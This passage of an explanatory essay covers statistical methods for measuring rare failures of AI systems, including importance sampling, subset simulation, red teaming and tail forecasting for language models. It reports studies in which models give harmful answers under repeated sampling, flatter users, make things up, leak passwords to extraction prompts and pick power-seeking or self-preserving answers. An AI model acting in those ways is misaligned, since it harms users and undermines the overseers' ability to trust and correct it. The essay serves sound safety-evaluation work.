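In the model, a firm has a fixed number of users and a list of ideas whose true quality is unknown. It assigns n users to an idea and observes the true quality plus Gaussian noise with variance σ²/n. It then uses Bayes' rule to combine the result with what past experiments show about ideas in general, and launches every idea whose expected quality is positive. Its payoff is the total true quality of the ideas it launches.

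The best strategy depends on the third moment, the average cube of an idea's quality. If it is finite, a very small test is nearly worthless because it will rarely change the firm's decision, so the firm should concentrate its users in fewer, larger tests. If it is infinite, even a small test can identify the largest successes, which account for most of the value.

A rough calculation shows why the third moment matters. A test with n users can detect only ideas whose quality is above the noise level, about σ/√n. If idea quality has tail index α, ideas above that level contribute an expected gain proportional to n^((α−1)/2). When α is below 3, the exponent is below 1, so each additional user adds less than the one before, and spreading users over more ideas increases the total expected gain. For a power law, the third moment is infinite exactly when α is 3 or less.

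The team analyzed about 1,500 experiments at Bing to find out which case applied. The first version of the paper, *A/B Testing* (2018), put the tail index of idea quality between 1 and 2. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (2019), mostly by the same authors, uses 1.31, a value close to their main estimate. At 1.31, the rough calculation implies that doubling the users in one test raises its value by 11 percent, while splitting the original users between two ideas raises the total value by 80 percent.

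*The inequality of A/B testing*, a marketing newsletter, quotes more results from a later draft. The best 2 percent of ideas produced 74.8 percent of Bing's past gains. Testing 20 percent more ideas with the same number of users would have raised productivity by 17.05 percent, and the rough calculation also gives about 17 percent. According to the draft, the extra testing would be profitable even if each experiment had fixed costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

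A firm that runs small tests should not believe every promising result. Even in a typical Bing experiment, with about 20 million users, the standard error is about seven times the size of a typical idea's effect. Most modest measured improvements are therefore luck, and the 2019 paper recommends shrinking them heavily toward zero while leaving the largest results almost unchanged. If launching an idea costs nothing, the firm should launch any idea whose measured effect is more than 0.47 standard errors above zero. If a launch costs as much as a 0.01 percent gain in quality, the threshold rises to 2.39 standard errors. This partly answers the objection in *Ranking by Lifts* (2024) that the model leaves out false discoveries and the cost of implementation.

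Running more tests can be worthwhile even without heavy tails. Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, fitted Gaussian distributions to the effects of past experiments at Netflix and found that the company should test many more ideas on smaller samples if tests cost nothing. Very small tests are wasteful when effects are Gaussian, but the range of wasteful sizes can be narrow. *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* (Azevedo, Mao and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a firm with 1,000 business units in which the value of each extra unit tested starts to fall after 18. A standard sample-size calculation gives 890 units, but if testing on all 1,000 costs 1 percent of revenue, the best number is about 110.

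### Harms outside the metric

The case for many small tests assumes that the measured quality of an idea includes everything that matters. Bing's experiments measured percentage changes in a performance metric. If changes also cause a harm that this metric misses, launching more of them causes more of that harm.

Suppose a firm moves its users from one large test to ten small ones. At α = 1.31, the measured gain is 7 times as large by the rough calculation. Let v be the measured gain from the large test, and let h be the average hidden harm per idea tested. If the firm launches the same share of ideas either way, the large test is worth v − h and the ten small ones are worth 7v − 10h. The small tests are better only if h is less than two-thirds of v. If h is 0.8v, the large test produces a net benefit of 0.2v, while the small tests produce a net loss of v.

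Small tests also make a rare harm harder to notice. A test with 300,000 cases will probably include a harm as rare as the invented agent's, but a test with 30,000 cases has only a 26 percent chance of including one. Even the larger test helps only if somebody records the harm. Sudijono and colleagues also consider firms that give extra weight to losses, but that weight applies only to losses the metric includes.

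The argument for small tests therefore applies to finding gains, but not to approving a system that might cause rare, severe harm. A firm could use small tests to find promising changes, then run one much larger test of those changes together to measure harm. This would keep most of the benefit of testing many ideas, and a harm that several of the changes can cause would have more chances to appear.

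## Making rare outcomes appear in tests

If a test draws cases at the rate they occur in real use, nearly all of them will be decisions that were unlikely to produce a large harm or gain. An evaluator can instead pick more of the cases where those outcomes are more likely, then correct the result for that selection. This can cut the number of cases needed to measure how often a rare outcome occurs by a factor of a thousand, but it helps much less with measuring how large the outcome is.

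### Importance sampling

Each case x has probability p(x) in real use, and f(x) is the quantity the evaluator wants to average. For the frequency of large harms, f(x) is 1 if the case ends in a large harm and 0 otherwise. For expected harm, f(x) is the size of the loss. The true average, μ, is the sum of p(x)f(x) over all possible cases.

In importance sampling, the evaluator draws cases from a different distribution, q. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

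μ = Σ p(x)f(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x).

The ratio w(x) = p(x)/q(x) is the importance weight of case x. The true average is therefore the average of w(x)f(x) over cases drawn from q, and with n such cases the estimate is

[w(x₁)f(x₁) + … + w(xₙ)f(xₙ)]/n.

A case that the test makes 1,000 times as common gets a thousandth of the weight in the estimate. The estimate is correct on average as long as the test distribution q can produce every case where p(x)f(x) is not zero.

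Its variance, however, depends heavily on q:

variance = [Σ p(x)²f(x)²/q(x) − μ²]/n.

If f is never negative, the best sampling distribution is q(x) = p(x)f(x)/μ. Every draw then gives w(x)f(x) = μ, so the variance is zero and a single case gives the answer. Nobody can use this distribution, because it requires knowing μ, the quantity being estimated, but it shows what to aim for. The ideal test for the frequency of a harm contains only harmful cases, sampled in proportion to their real probabilities. The ideal test for expected harm samples each case in proportion to its probability times the size of its loss.

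Suppose all of the invented agent's large harms arise from one recognizable kind of decision, such as irreversible payments, which make up 1 in 1,000 of its decisions. Large harms are then 1,000 times as common among these payments as among all decisions, at 1 in 100. A test of 10,000 such payments will contain about 100 large harms. Each is weighted by 0.001, the payments' share of all decisions, so the estimated overall rate is 100 × 0.001/10,000, or 1 in 100,000. The number of harms will typically vary by about 10 between tests, a relative error near 10 percent. Ordinary sampling would need 10 million decisions to be as precise. The evaluator also has to know how common these payments are in real use. If they make up 1 in 500 decisions instead of 1 in 1,000, the true rate of large harms is twice the estimate.

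### Why severity stays uncertain

The 100 harms still come from the same Pareto distribution with α = 1.2, so they are much less informative about average severity. About 1 large harm in 64 exceeds 1.6 million units, but harms of that size account for half of the expected harm. About one test in five would contain no harm that large, and the average severity in those tests would be around 150,000 units, half the true average.

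Estimating the tail index α does not solve the problem. With 100 harms, the Hill estimator has a standard error of 0.12, so a typical 95% interval for α would run from about 0.96 to 1.44. The corresponding range for average severity would start at about 165,000 units and have no upper limit.

The evaluator can do better by favoring high-stakes payments too. If the test could select harms in proportion to their size, half of those selected would exceed 1.6 million units. This works only if something visible in advance, such as the payment amount, predicts the loss. Even then, a test is unlikely to realistically stage losses above 5 billion units, which occur once in 100 billion decisions but account for a tenth of the agent's expected harm.

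The evaluator can use the same method to study rare gains. Suppose all of the agent's large gains come from 1 percent of its tasks, perhaps the unusually difficult ones. A test of 10,000 such tasks would produce about 1,000 large gains, as many as a million ordinary decisions would, and the relative error in their estimated frequency would be about 3 percent. The evaluator should run this test separately from the test for harms, since a test full of irreversible payments may contain few tasks that could produce a large gain.

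### Studies of language models

Researchers have begun to use these methods on language models, starting with very small ones. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how often models with one, two and four layers would pick a particular token (a word or fragment of a word) as their next output when given random text, such as a jumble of English words or Python code. To find the true rates, they ran the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight distributions. They then chose tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and allowed each estimation method 65,536 runs of the model, too few for direct sampling to be useful.

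Two versions of importance sampling did best, beating two methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activity without having to produce the rare output. But the comparison was easier than a real evaluation would be, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates of other tokens. Someone measuring an unknown harm has no true rates to fit. The true rates were also rough at the low end, since an output with a rate of 1 in a billion would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

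Later work studies whole answers instead of single tokens. A chat model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse the same request thousands of times and then comply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models, 10,000 times each, and scored the answers with an automatic judge. They compared the results with a single answer to each request, generated by always choosing the most likely next word.

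| Model | Harmful single answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% of requests |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The safety ranking of the models also depended on the number of samples. At first, the larger Llama model gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen did, but after 1,000 samples per request, it had done so for more requests than Qwen.

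Angell and colleagues then made each model more likely to fail and sampled answers from the altered version. They weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 direct samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. They also used the method to measure how often two of the models flattered users or made things up. It saved more effort on flattery, the rarer behavior.

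Direct sampling on this scale can't check probabilities much below 1 in 10,000. Some estimates are far lower, including one of 5 in a trillion, and should carry little weight. Each estimate also applies only to the exact wording of the request. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the models being tested, some probabilities changed by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the larger Llama model's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28 percent. To estimate the rate in real use, an evaluator therefore has to sample the ways people phrase requests as well as the model's answers.

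Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, measured rarer outcomes, but with a much simpler model. They estimated how often TinyStories-8M, which writes children's stories, produces text that is very hard to read. Their procedure repeatedly cuts a story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favors text that is hard to read. They then reweight the results to correct for this bias. Direct sampling used about 400 million generated tokens to produce 4.2 million stories, of which very few were extreme. The biased procedure used about as many tokens and measured outcomes that were orders of magnitude rarer.

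Doubling the length of the run changed some tail estimates by nearly their full size, so Dorman and colleagues expect those estimates to be accurate only to within an order of magnitude. The rare stories were still useful. Many of the hardest to read consisted largely of one syllable repeated dozens of times, and the model had assigned some of them a surprisingly high probability.

Readability suits this procedure because it varies by degrees, so the sampler can move gradually toward harder text. Most decisions cause no harm, so the sampler has no gradual change in harm to follow. For such cases, Dorman and colleagues suggest a substitute measure that rises smoothly and correlates with the outcome of interest.

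### Subset simulation

With a measure of that kind, an evaluator can also approach a rare failure in stages. Subset simulation defines a series of increasingly severe events F₁, F₂, …, Fₘ, each contained in the one before, with the failure itself as the last. Its probability is then a product of larger ones:

P(failure) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁).

An evaluator can split an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 into five stages, each with a probability of 1 in 10. The evaluator runs 1,000 random cases, scores them and keeps the 100 with the highest scores. The lowest of those scores becomes the first threshold. The evaluator then makes small random changes to the 100 cases and accepts only results that still pass the threshold, using a rule that preserves the proportions in which such cases really occur. When there are 1,000 cases again, the top 100 set the next threshold.

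For the invented agent's large harms, this would take 4,600 decisions, made up of 1,000 in the first stage and 900 new ones in each of the other four. If the cases were independent, the relative error would be about 21 percent, and ordinary sampling would need 2.2 million decisions to match it. The real error would be larger, because altered copies of the same case resemble each other. Losses above 1.6 million units are 64 times rarer, but reaching them would take only two more stages, or 1,800 more decisions. The method requires a score that rises steadily as a decision gets closer to disaster. If harms arrive without warning, high-scoring cases are no more likely to fail than the rest, and the later stages do not help.

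*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RareTrap, a system that uses subset simulation on chat models. One of the behaviors measured was runaway length, for which the number of tokens in the response is a natural score. The run for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort took 3,700 prompts.

| Stage | Length threshold (tokens) | Share passing, given the previous stage | Probability so far |
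|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 492 | 10% | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1,022 | 10% | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 2,243 | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 6,000 | 23.3% | 1 in 4,300 |

The method needs only a model's responses, so outsiders can use it on commercial systems. With a limit of 20,000 tokens, the estimated probability was 1.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort and 0.03 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort. Among ten open-weight models given the same distribution of prompts, the estimate ranged from 0.13 percent for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to 100 percent for Phi-4-reasoning.

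These probabilities apply only to RareTrap's own prompts, not to real use. Each prompt is a string of 40 tokens that a random process picks from a language model's vocabulary, so it looks nothing like an ordinary request. A safety filter blocked 73 percent of the initial prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The results also depend heavily on which model's vocabulary is used. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B ran past 20,000 tokens on 55 percent of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but on only 0.9 percent of those built from another model's. Eshra and colleagues call their results controlled reference measures, useful for comparing models on the same prompts. They checked four settings against direct sampling and found good agreement, but they make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events.

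### When a few weights dominate

Importance sampling becomes unreliable when a few cases have much larger weights than the rest. Long outputs are especially prone to this because a response's weight is the product of one probability ratio per token. If the original model is 10 percent more likely than the altered one to write each of 100 tokens, the response has a weight of about 14,000. Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024) warn in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* that in problems with many dimensions, a few draws can dominate the estimate even when its variance is finite.

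The standard error is a poor guide to this problem because it leaves out the effect of any large weights that the sample missed. Vehtari and colleagues instead fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest weights (the top 300 in a test of 10,000 cases). The fitted shape parameter, k̂, estimates 1/α for the weights. They also stabilize the weighted estimate by replacing the largest weights with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution.

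| k̂ (more than about 2,000 cases) | Tail index of the weights | Stabilized estimate |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.7 | above 1.4 | reliable |
| 0.7 to 1 | 1 to 1.4 | large bias, unreliable |
| 1 or more | 1 or less | the average may not exist |

In smaller tests, k̂ must meet a stricter limit for the estimate to be reliable. The limit is 1 − 1/log₁₀(S) for S cases, which gives 0.5 for 100 cases and 0.67 for 1,000. R Documentation's *Diagnostics for Pareto smoothed importance sampling (PSIS)*, a guide to software for these calculations, advises that more cases may help when k̂ lies between this limit and 0.7. Advice from before 2024 used fixed thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7. The limit is capped at 0.7 for a practical reason, which is that halving the error at that value already takes about ten times as many cases.

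Checking the weights is not enough if the outcomes are heavy tailed. All the cases in the test of irreversible payments have the same weight, so a check of the weights alone would find no problem. When outcomes have no upper limit, Vehtari and colleagues suggest a separate k̂ for the weight multiplied by the outcome. Its true value is 1/1.5 = 0.67 for the agent's large gains, just below the threshold of 0.7, and 1/1.2 = 0.83 for its large harms, well above it. The estimate of average gain should therefore pass, and the estimate of average harm should fail. With only 100 harms, however, k̂ has a standard error of about 0.18, so it would wrongly fall below 0.7 roughly one time in four.

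### Failures that the test never reaches

A diagnostic calculated from the cases in a test can't reveal kinds of failure the test didn't cover. Suppose only four-fifths of the invented agent's large harms come from irreversible payments, and the rest come from ordinary decisions that nobody thought risky. A test of only payments would put the rate at 0.8 in 100,000 however long it ran, and nothing in the data would look wrong. The missing fifth might also include the most severe harms.

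The standard precaution is to draw some cases from real use. If a tenth of the test cases come from real use, no case can have a weight above 10, and the estimate is again correct on average. But any single test is still likely to give a wrong estimate. Among 10,000 cases, 1,000 would now come from real use, and the chance that they include one of the overlooked harms is only 0.2 percent. Without one, the estimate would still be about 0.8 in 100,000. With one, the harm's weight of 10 would raise the estimate to about 1 in 1,000, 100 times the true rate.

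By the rule of three, if 1,000 ordinary draws produce no harm, an overlooked kind of harm could still occur in up to about 3 in 1,000 draws. A targeted test therefore depends on a good prior argument about where failures can occur. Incident reports, near misses, and tests aimed at several suspected causes can support that argument.

### When false alarms outnumber real harms

Automatic judges make mistakes, and when harms are rare, false alarms can greatly inflate the estimated rate of harm. Suppose a judge catches every large harm but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless decisions. Among a million decisions by the invented agent, it would flag about 10 real harms and 1,000 harmless decisions, so the estimated rate would be about 100 times the true rate. A judge that missed a fifth of the real harms but raised no false alarms would give an estimate only 20 percent too low.

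Subtracting the judge's known error rate does not help much. To estimate that rate to within 1 percent of its value, the evaluator would need about 10,000 confirmed false alarms, which means checking about 10 million harmless decisions. Even then, the remaining uncertainty would be as large as the harm rate.

A targeted test can reduce the error caused by false alarms. Among 10,000 irreversible payments, the same judge would flag about 100 real harms and 10 harmless payments, so the estimate would be only about 10 percent too high. Adding ordinary cases as a precaution brings the error back, because each of them has a weight of 10. The judge would raise about one false alarm among 1,000 ordinary cases, and that alone would add 1 in 1,000 to the estimated rate. A person should therefore check flagged cases, beginning with those that have the largest weights.

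Judge errors could also inflate the counts in Angell and colleagues' study. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 safe answer in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" answer to 63 percent of requests after 10,000 samples per request, even if every answer were safe. But Olmo-3-7B gave a flagged answer to only 17.9 percent of requests, so if the judge errs equally often on every model and request, its false alarm rate can't be much above 2 in 100,000. False alarms would then explain less than a quarter of the 74 percent found for the larger Llama model, though they could still account for many of the very low estimated probabilities.

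Wu and Hilton discuss a related problem in testing for catastrophic behavior on a very wide range of inputs. They suggest defining catastrophe so strictly that a model could not meet the definition by accident. This would prevent many false alarms but ignore lesser harms.

### Evaluating a new system from an old system's logs

An evaluator may have records of an old system's decisions and want to know how a new system would have performed. This is importance sampling again, with the old system supplying the cases. Each logged decision gets the weight

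w = (probability that the new system would take this action)/(probability that the old system took it).

Suppose the old system took a bold action 1 percent of the time, and the new one would take it half the time. Reweighting the old system's log to match the new system gives each bold action a weight of 50 and each cautious one a weight of about 0.5. In a log of 10,000 decisions, the 100 bold ones then carry half of the total weight. If one bold action in 1,000 causes a large harm, there is a 90 percent chance that the log contains no such harm from its 100 bold actions.

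*Quantile Off-Policy Evaluation via Deep Conditional Generative Learning* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2022) sets out the usual assumptions. The old system must have had some chance of taking every action, and the logs must record everything that influenced both its choice and the outcome. A system that always acts the same way in the same situation fails the first condition, so its logs contain no information about the alternatives.

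The weights grow quickly when a task has several steps. If the new agent always takes an action that the old one took half the time, only about 1 logged task in 1,024 will match its behavior over 10 steps, and that task will have a weight of 1,024. Over 20 steps, about one task in a million will match. *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) notes that the variance grows exponentially with the number of steps, and studies what happens when the rewards are heavy tailed too. If the weights and rewards are independent, their product has a tail at least as heavy as the heavier of the two.

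Zhu and colleagues apply median-of-means to the logs. On standard simulated tasks with heavy-tailed rewards, their methods were 1.5 to 30 times as accurate as the usual ones. Xu and colleagues estimate many quantiles of the outcome and average them, which reduced the mean squared error by about 15 to 50 percent. They applied this to, among other things, the time people spend on a short-video platform, which is extremely heavy tailed. Both methods make estimates more stable, but neither can add outcomes missing from the logs. Median-of-means can also discard rare gains that are in the logs, as it did in the short trial of the invented agent.

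### Searching for failures

Red teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail, is often the quickest way to produce a rare failure. One example may be all a developer needs to find and fix the fault. But as Eshra and colleagues point out, the search doesn't show how probable failure is. If a red team makes 1,000 attempts and causes 50 failures, the 5 percent rate applies to those attempts, not to ordinary use. A search that finds nothing doesn't put an upper bound on the failure rate in ordinary use either, since the rule of three assumes a random sample of real cases.

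Wu and Hilton observe that any search method can become a form of importance sampling if the evaluator can calculate the weights. Calculating them requires knowing how likely the search was to try each input and how likely that input is in real use. An automated search may record the first probability, but a human red team almost never can.

The probability of a failure in ordinary use is the right measure for accidents but can be misleading for deliberate misuse, because attackers choose their requests and can repeat them. If a request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, someone who makes it 10,000 times has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one. For misuse, the effort needed to find a failure is therefore more informative than how often ordinary users would encounter it.

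Like red teaming, importance sampling works only if it finds at least some failures. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. No feasible search could find an input that produces one particular code, but treating the codes as random gives the probability immediately. Wu and Hilton try to estimate probabilities from a model's internal activity, without finding failures first. So far, these methods have been less accurate than importance sampling, even on very small models.

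## Forecasting failures worse than any seen in testing

An evaluator can learn about failures without producing any by measuring how close each test input comes to causing one. From the inputs that come closest, the evaluator can estimate how fast the danger grows as inputs get rarer, then extrapolate to inputs too rare to appear in the test. OpenAI's method of replaying conversations, by contrast, only measures behaviors common enough to occur during the replay.

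Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mostly at Anthropic, introduced a method of this kind for language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They call it the Gumbel-tail method, after the Gumbel distribution, which is the ξ = 0 case of the limit theorem for the largest value in a sample.

### Extending a line from the ten riskiest queries

A model's answers to the same query vary, so each query has some probability p of producing the behavior, even if the behavior never appears in testing. The forecast takes five steps.

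1. Estimate p for every query in the test, either by sampling many answers or, if the behavior is writing one particular sentence, by calculating the model's probability of writing it.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
3. Rank the queries by score, and give the ith highest of M queries a rarity of i/(M + 1). The riskiest of 999 queries then stands for queries as rare as 1 in 1,000.
4. Fit a straight line, ln(rarity) = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores.
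5. For a deployment of n queries, find the score at which the line reaches a rarity of 1/n, and convert it back to a probability.

The score rises with p and has no upper limit as p approaches 1, so the line can continue indefinitely without implying a probability above 1.

Suppose an evaluator tests 999 queries, and the ten highest scores lie exactly on a line. The tenth-riskiest query has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing the behavior, and the riskiest has a 1 in 10,000 chance.

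| Rarity of query | Probability p | −ln p | Score ψ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | 13.8 | −2.63 | test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 9.21 | −2.22 | test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 6.14 | −1.81 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | 4.09 | −1.41 | forecast |
| 1 in 1 million | 6.5% | 2.73 | −1.00 | forecast |

Each tenfold increase in rarity adds 0.405 to the score, which multiplies −ln p by two-thirds. If the evaluator had sampled one answer per query, the behavior would almost certainly not have appeared in the test. But the line implies that the riskiest of 100,000 queries will produce it 1.7 percent of the time.

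The forecast is sensitive to the slope. If the line had passed through a probability of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000 at the second row, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about 50 times lower.

### Three forecasts from one line

Worst-query risk is the highest probability of failure, p, for any query in deployment, here 1.7 percent for 100,000 queries. It matters most when somebody can find that query and keep repeating it.

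Behavior frequency is the share of queries whose p exceeds a chosen threshold. In the example, the line reaches a p of 10 percent at a rarity of about 1 in 2.6 million, so that share of queries is forecast to produce the behavior at least one time in ten.

Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behavior when the model answers each query once. In the example, it is about 12 percent for 100,000 queries. Around nine-tenths of that comes from queries rarer than 1 in 1,000, so it depends almost entirely on the extrapolated part of the line. Aggregate risk can be high even if each query is unlikely to produce the behavior, and it is the relevant figure when even one failure is unacceptable.

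### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a model wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the information. The team used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which assumes that −ln p is lognormal.

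| | Gumbel-tail | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, average error in orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst-query risk, share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Behavior frequency, average error | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk from 1,000 test queries, average error | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. In the same paper, 72 percent of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method is usually informative, but a user can't tell from a single forecast whether it is one of the bad ones. Larger test sets reduced the average error, which was between 1.2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude with 1,000 queries.

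Some error is unavoidable because how bad the worst query in a deployment is depends partly on luck. In the invented example, even someone who knew the whole distribution of p could say only that the highest of 100,000 values had a 90 percent chance of falling between 0.7 and 8.8 percent.

Most of these experiments measured the model's probability of writing one specific sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with 3 for assuming that the worst query in the test would remain the worst. The probabilities in this experiment were often large, which limits how far off a forecast can be.

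The team also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different system prompts (standing instructions from a developer). The Gumbel-tail method had about half the error of the lognormal method on single questions, but the two did about equally well on scores that combined ten questions.

### What licenses the straight line

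Extreme value theory only partly justifies a straight line. A tail gives a straight line only if ξ = 0, and even then only in the limit. The normal distribution has such a tail, but its curve keeps bending at any depth an evaluator could reach. The theory is therefore compatible with both the lognormal comparison and the Gumbel-tail line, and we can't use it to tell which is more accurate for a test of 1,000 queries.

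Jones and colleagues also draw an analogy with scaling laws, which describe how a language model's prediction error falls in a straight line on a log-log plot as developers train it for longer. Like training, searching through more queries for the one most likely to work is a kind of optimization, so they suggest that −ln p for the best query might fall in the same way. I would put little weight on this analogy. Their stronger evidence is that the plotted scores looked roughly like a straight line in most of their experiments.

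Those experiments extrapolated at most a thousandfold. The team expects the method to work for billions of queries too, since that means extending the line only a little further on the log-log plot. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold extrapolation, twice as long on that plot as any they checked.

### Noise, curvature and missing kinds of input

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, work out why such forecasts miss. For the highest score in deployment,

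forecast − actual ≈ noise + curvature − missing kinds.

The noise comes from random sampling of the test queries. The riskiest of 999 test queries might be a 1-in-300 query or a 1-in-5,000 one, but the method always treats it as 1 in 1,000. The distribution of this error is the same for every model, apart from a scale factor, and on average the error makes the forecast too high. With ten scores, a perfectly straight tail and a deployment 100 times the size of the test, the average forecast equals the expected worst case for a deployment 4.6 times that size. This upward bias may help explain why only 34 percent of the worst-query forecasts above were too low.

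How the scores curve away from the line depends on the model. The forecast is too low if scores rise faster with rarity than the line does, and too high if they level off.

The last term can be the most dangerous. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 queries in the invented case uses a trick that works half the time. A test of 999 queries has a 90 percent chance of containing no such query, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. If the test contains none, the evaluator would still forecast a worst-query risk of 1.7 percent, when the true figure is at least 50 percent, and an aggregate risk of 12 percent, when the true figure is over 99 percent.

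A better formula would not help. Nine tests in ten would give identical results for this model and for one that is immune to the trick but otherwise the same. Any forecasting method would produce the same forecast for both models from those results, so it would be wrong about at least one. As with a targeted test, the evaluator has to learn about the trick from another source.

A small change in how people use the model can have the same effect. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two input distributions can be almost identical by two standard measures of difference and still have worst cases arbitrarily far apart, once the deployment is large enough.

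Another test applied the method to 85,601 real user prompts labeled toxic in a public collection of conversations. The score was based on the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. For all eleven models tested, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the forecast was too low for at least one deployment size. The true worst probability was between 5 and 246 times the typical forecast, with no clear trend by model size.

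Those factors are for the deployment size at which each model's forecast was worst, and the test sets had only 44 prompts, fewer than half as many as the smallest in the original study. Forecasts can also be too high. For a closely related score on one of the same models, forecasts for deployments ten times the size of the test were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts, but too high with 5,000 or 25,000. The results on toxic prompts show that forecasts are sometimes far too low on real inputs, but not that they usually are.

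### Training a model to fail predictably

If the shape of the tail is a property of the model, developers can change it. Schwarzer and Niekum repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large set that simulates deployment. They use the test set to forecast the highest risk scores in the simulated deployment, then adjust the model to reduce the squared error of the forecast. A model could also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous, so they apply only the parts of each adjustment that would lower an input's risk score.

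They tried this in two artificial settings. In a password game, Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, is told never to reveal a password, and the prompts are attempts to extract it. In a gridworld, an agent must reach a goal on a small board while avoiding traps. In both, a rare and dangerous kind of input was usually missing from the test set but present in deployment.

| | Password game | Gridworld |
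|---|---|---|
| Inputs in test set and deployment | 44 and 891 | 96 and 1,920 |
| Rare kind of input | optimized attacks, 0.32% | boards full of traps, 0.15% |
| Reduction in squared error from training for forecasts | 60-fold | 14-fold |
| Reduction from training only to lower risk | under 6-fold | 15-fold |
| Reduction from correcting the forecast, same model | under 6-fold | 6-fold |

Squared errors make the gains look larger than they are. A 60-fold reduction in squared error divides the typical error by about 8, and a 14-fold reduction divides it by about 4. In the password game, the typical error fell from a factor of about 57 to 1.8, which is still a big improvement. In the gridworld, ordinary training to earn more reward did just as well until the team also applied a simple correction to the forecasts, after which the reductions were 52-fold and 26-fold.

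Results on real prompts are much weaker. After the first attempt at training, the models answered ordinary questions mostly with rows of asterisks. A second version, designed to change the models as little as possible, reduced the squared error on toxic prompts 3.2-fold, and the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

### Whether this training could hide risk

In an early version of the password game, training without the safeguard against raising scores made the model more dangerous. The forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11 percent to over 50 percent. An evaluator who looked only at forecast accuracy would have called this a success. With the safeguard and the final training recipe, the highest leak probability fell by about 40 orders of magnitude.

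A model might also learn to fail in ways the score doesn't measure. The password score depends only on the first token of a reply, so the model could lower it by leaking the password a few words later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in a larger model by sampling 8,064 longer replies. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, 170 times after the first token, and the trained model never did. By the rule of three, that puts the trained model's leak rate on these prompts below about 1 in 2,700. This bound assumes independent replies, and these weren't quite independent because each prompt supplied four. The result is reassuring, but the sample is too small to confirm a drop of 40 orders of magnitude.

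Part of the gain comes from squeezing the scores closer together, which shrinks every error without making the tail straighter. In a harder version of the password game, the team calculated how the squared error would have changed if the spread of the scores had stayed the same. The main method would have made it five times worse, while the gentler method would still have improved it 3.5-fold. The team treats this calculation as a diagnostic, not as the true measure of success. Lower and more tightly grouped scores are good for safety if they track the real risk, but the 60-fold figure isn't evidence of a straighter tail.

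I worry most about kinds of failure that the training never included. The passwords and boards used for checking were new, but they came from the same families of attacks and layouts as the training ones. Training can make forecasts excellent for those families and leave another weakness untouched, and the evaluator may then trust the forecast more than before. Developers who use this method should keep some kinds of attack out of training and use them only to check the result.

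### Likelihood is not damage

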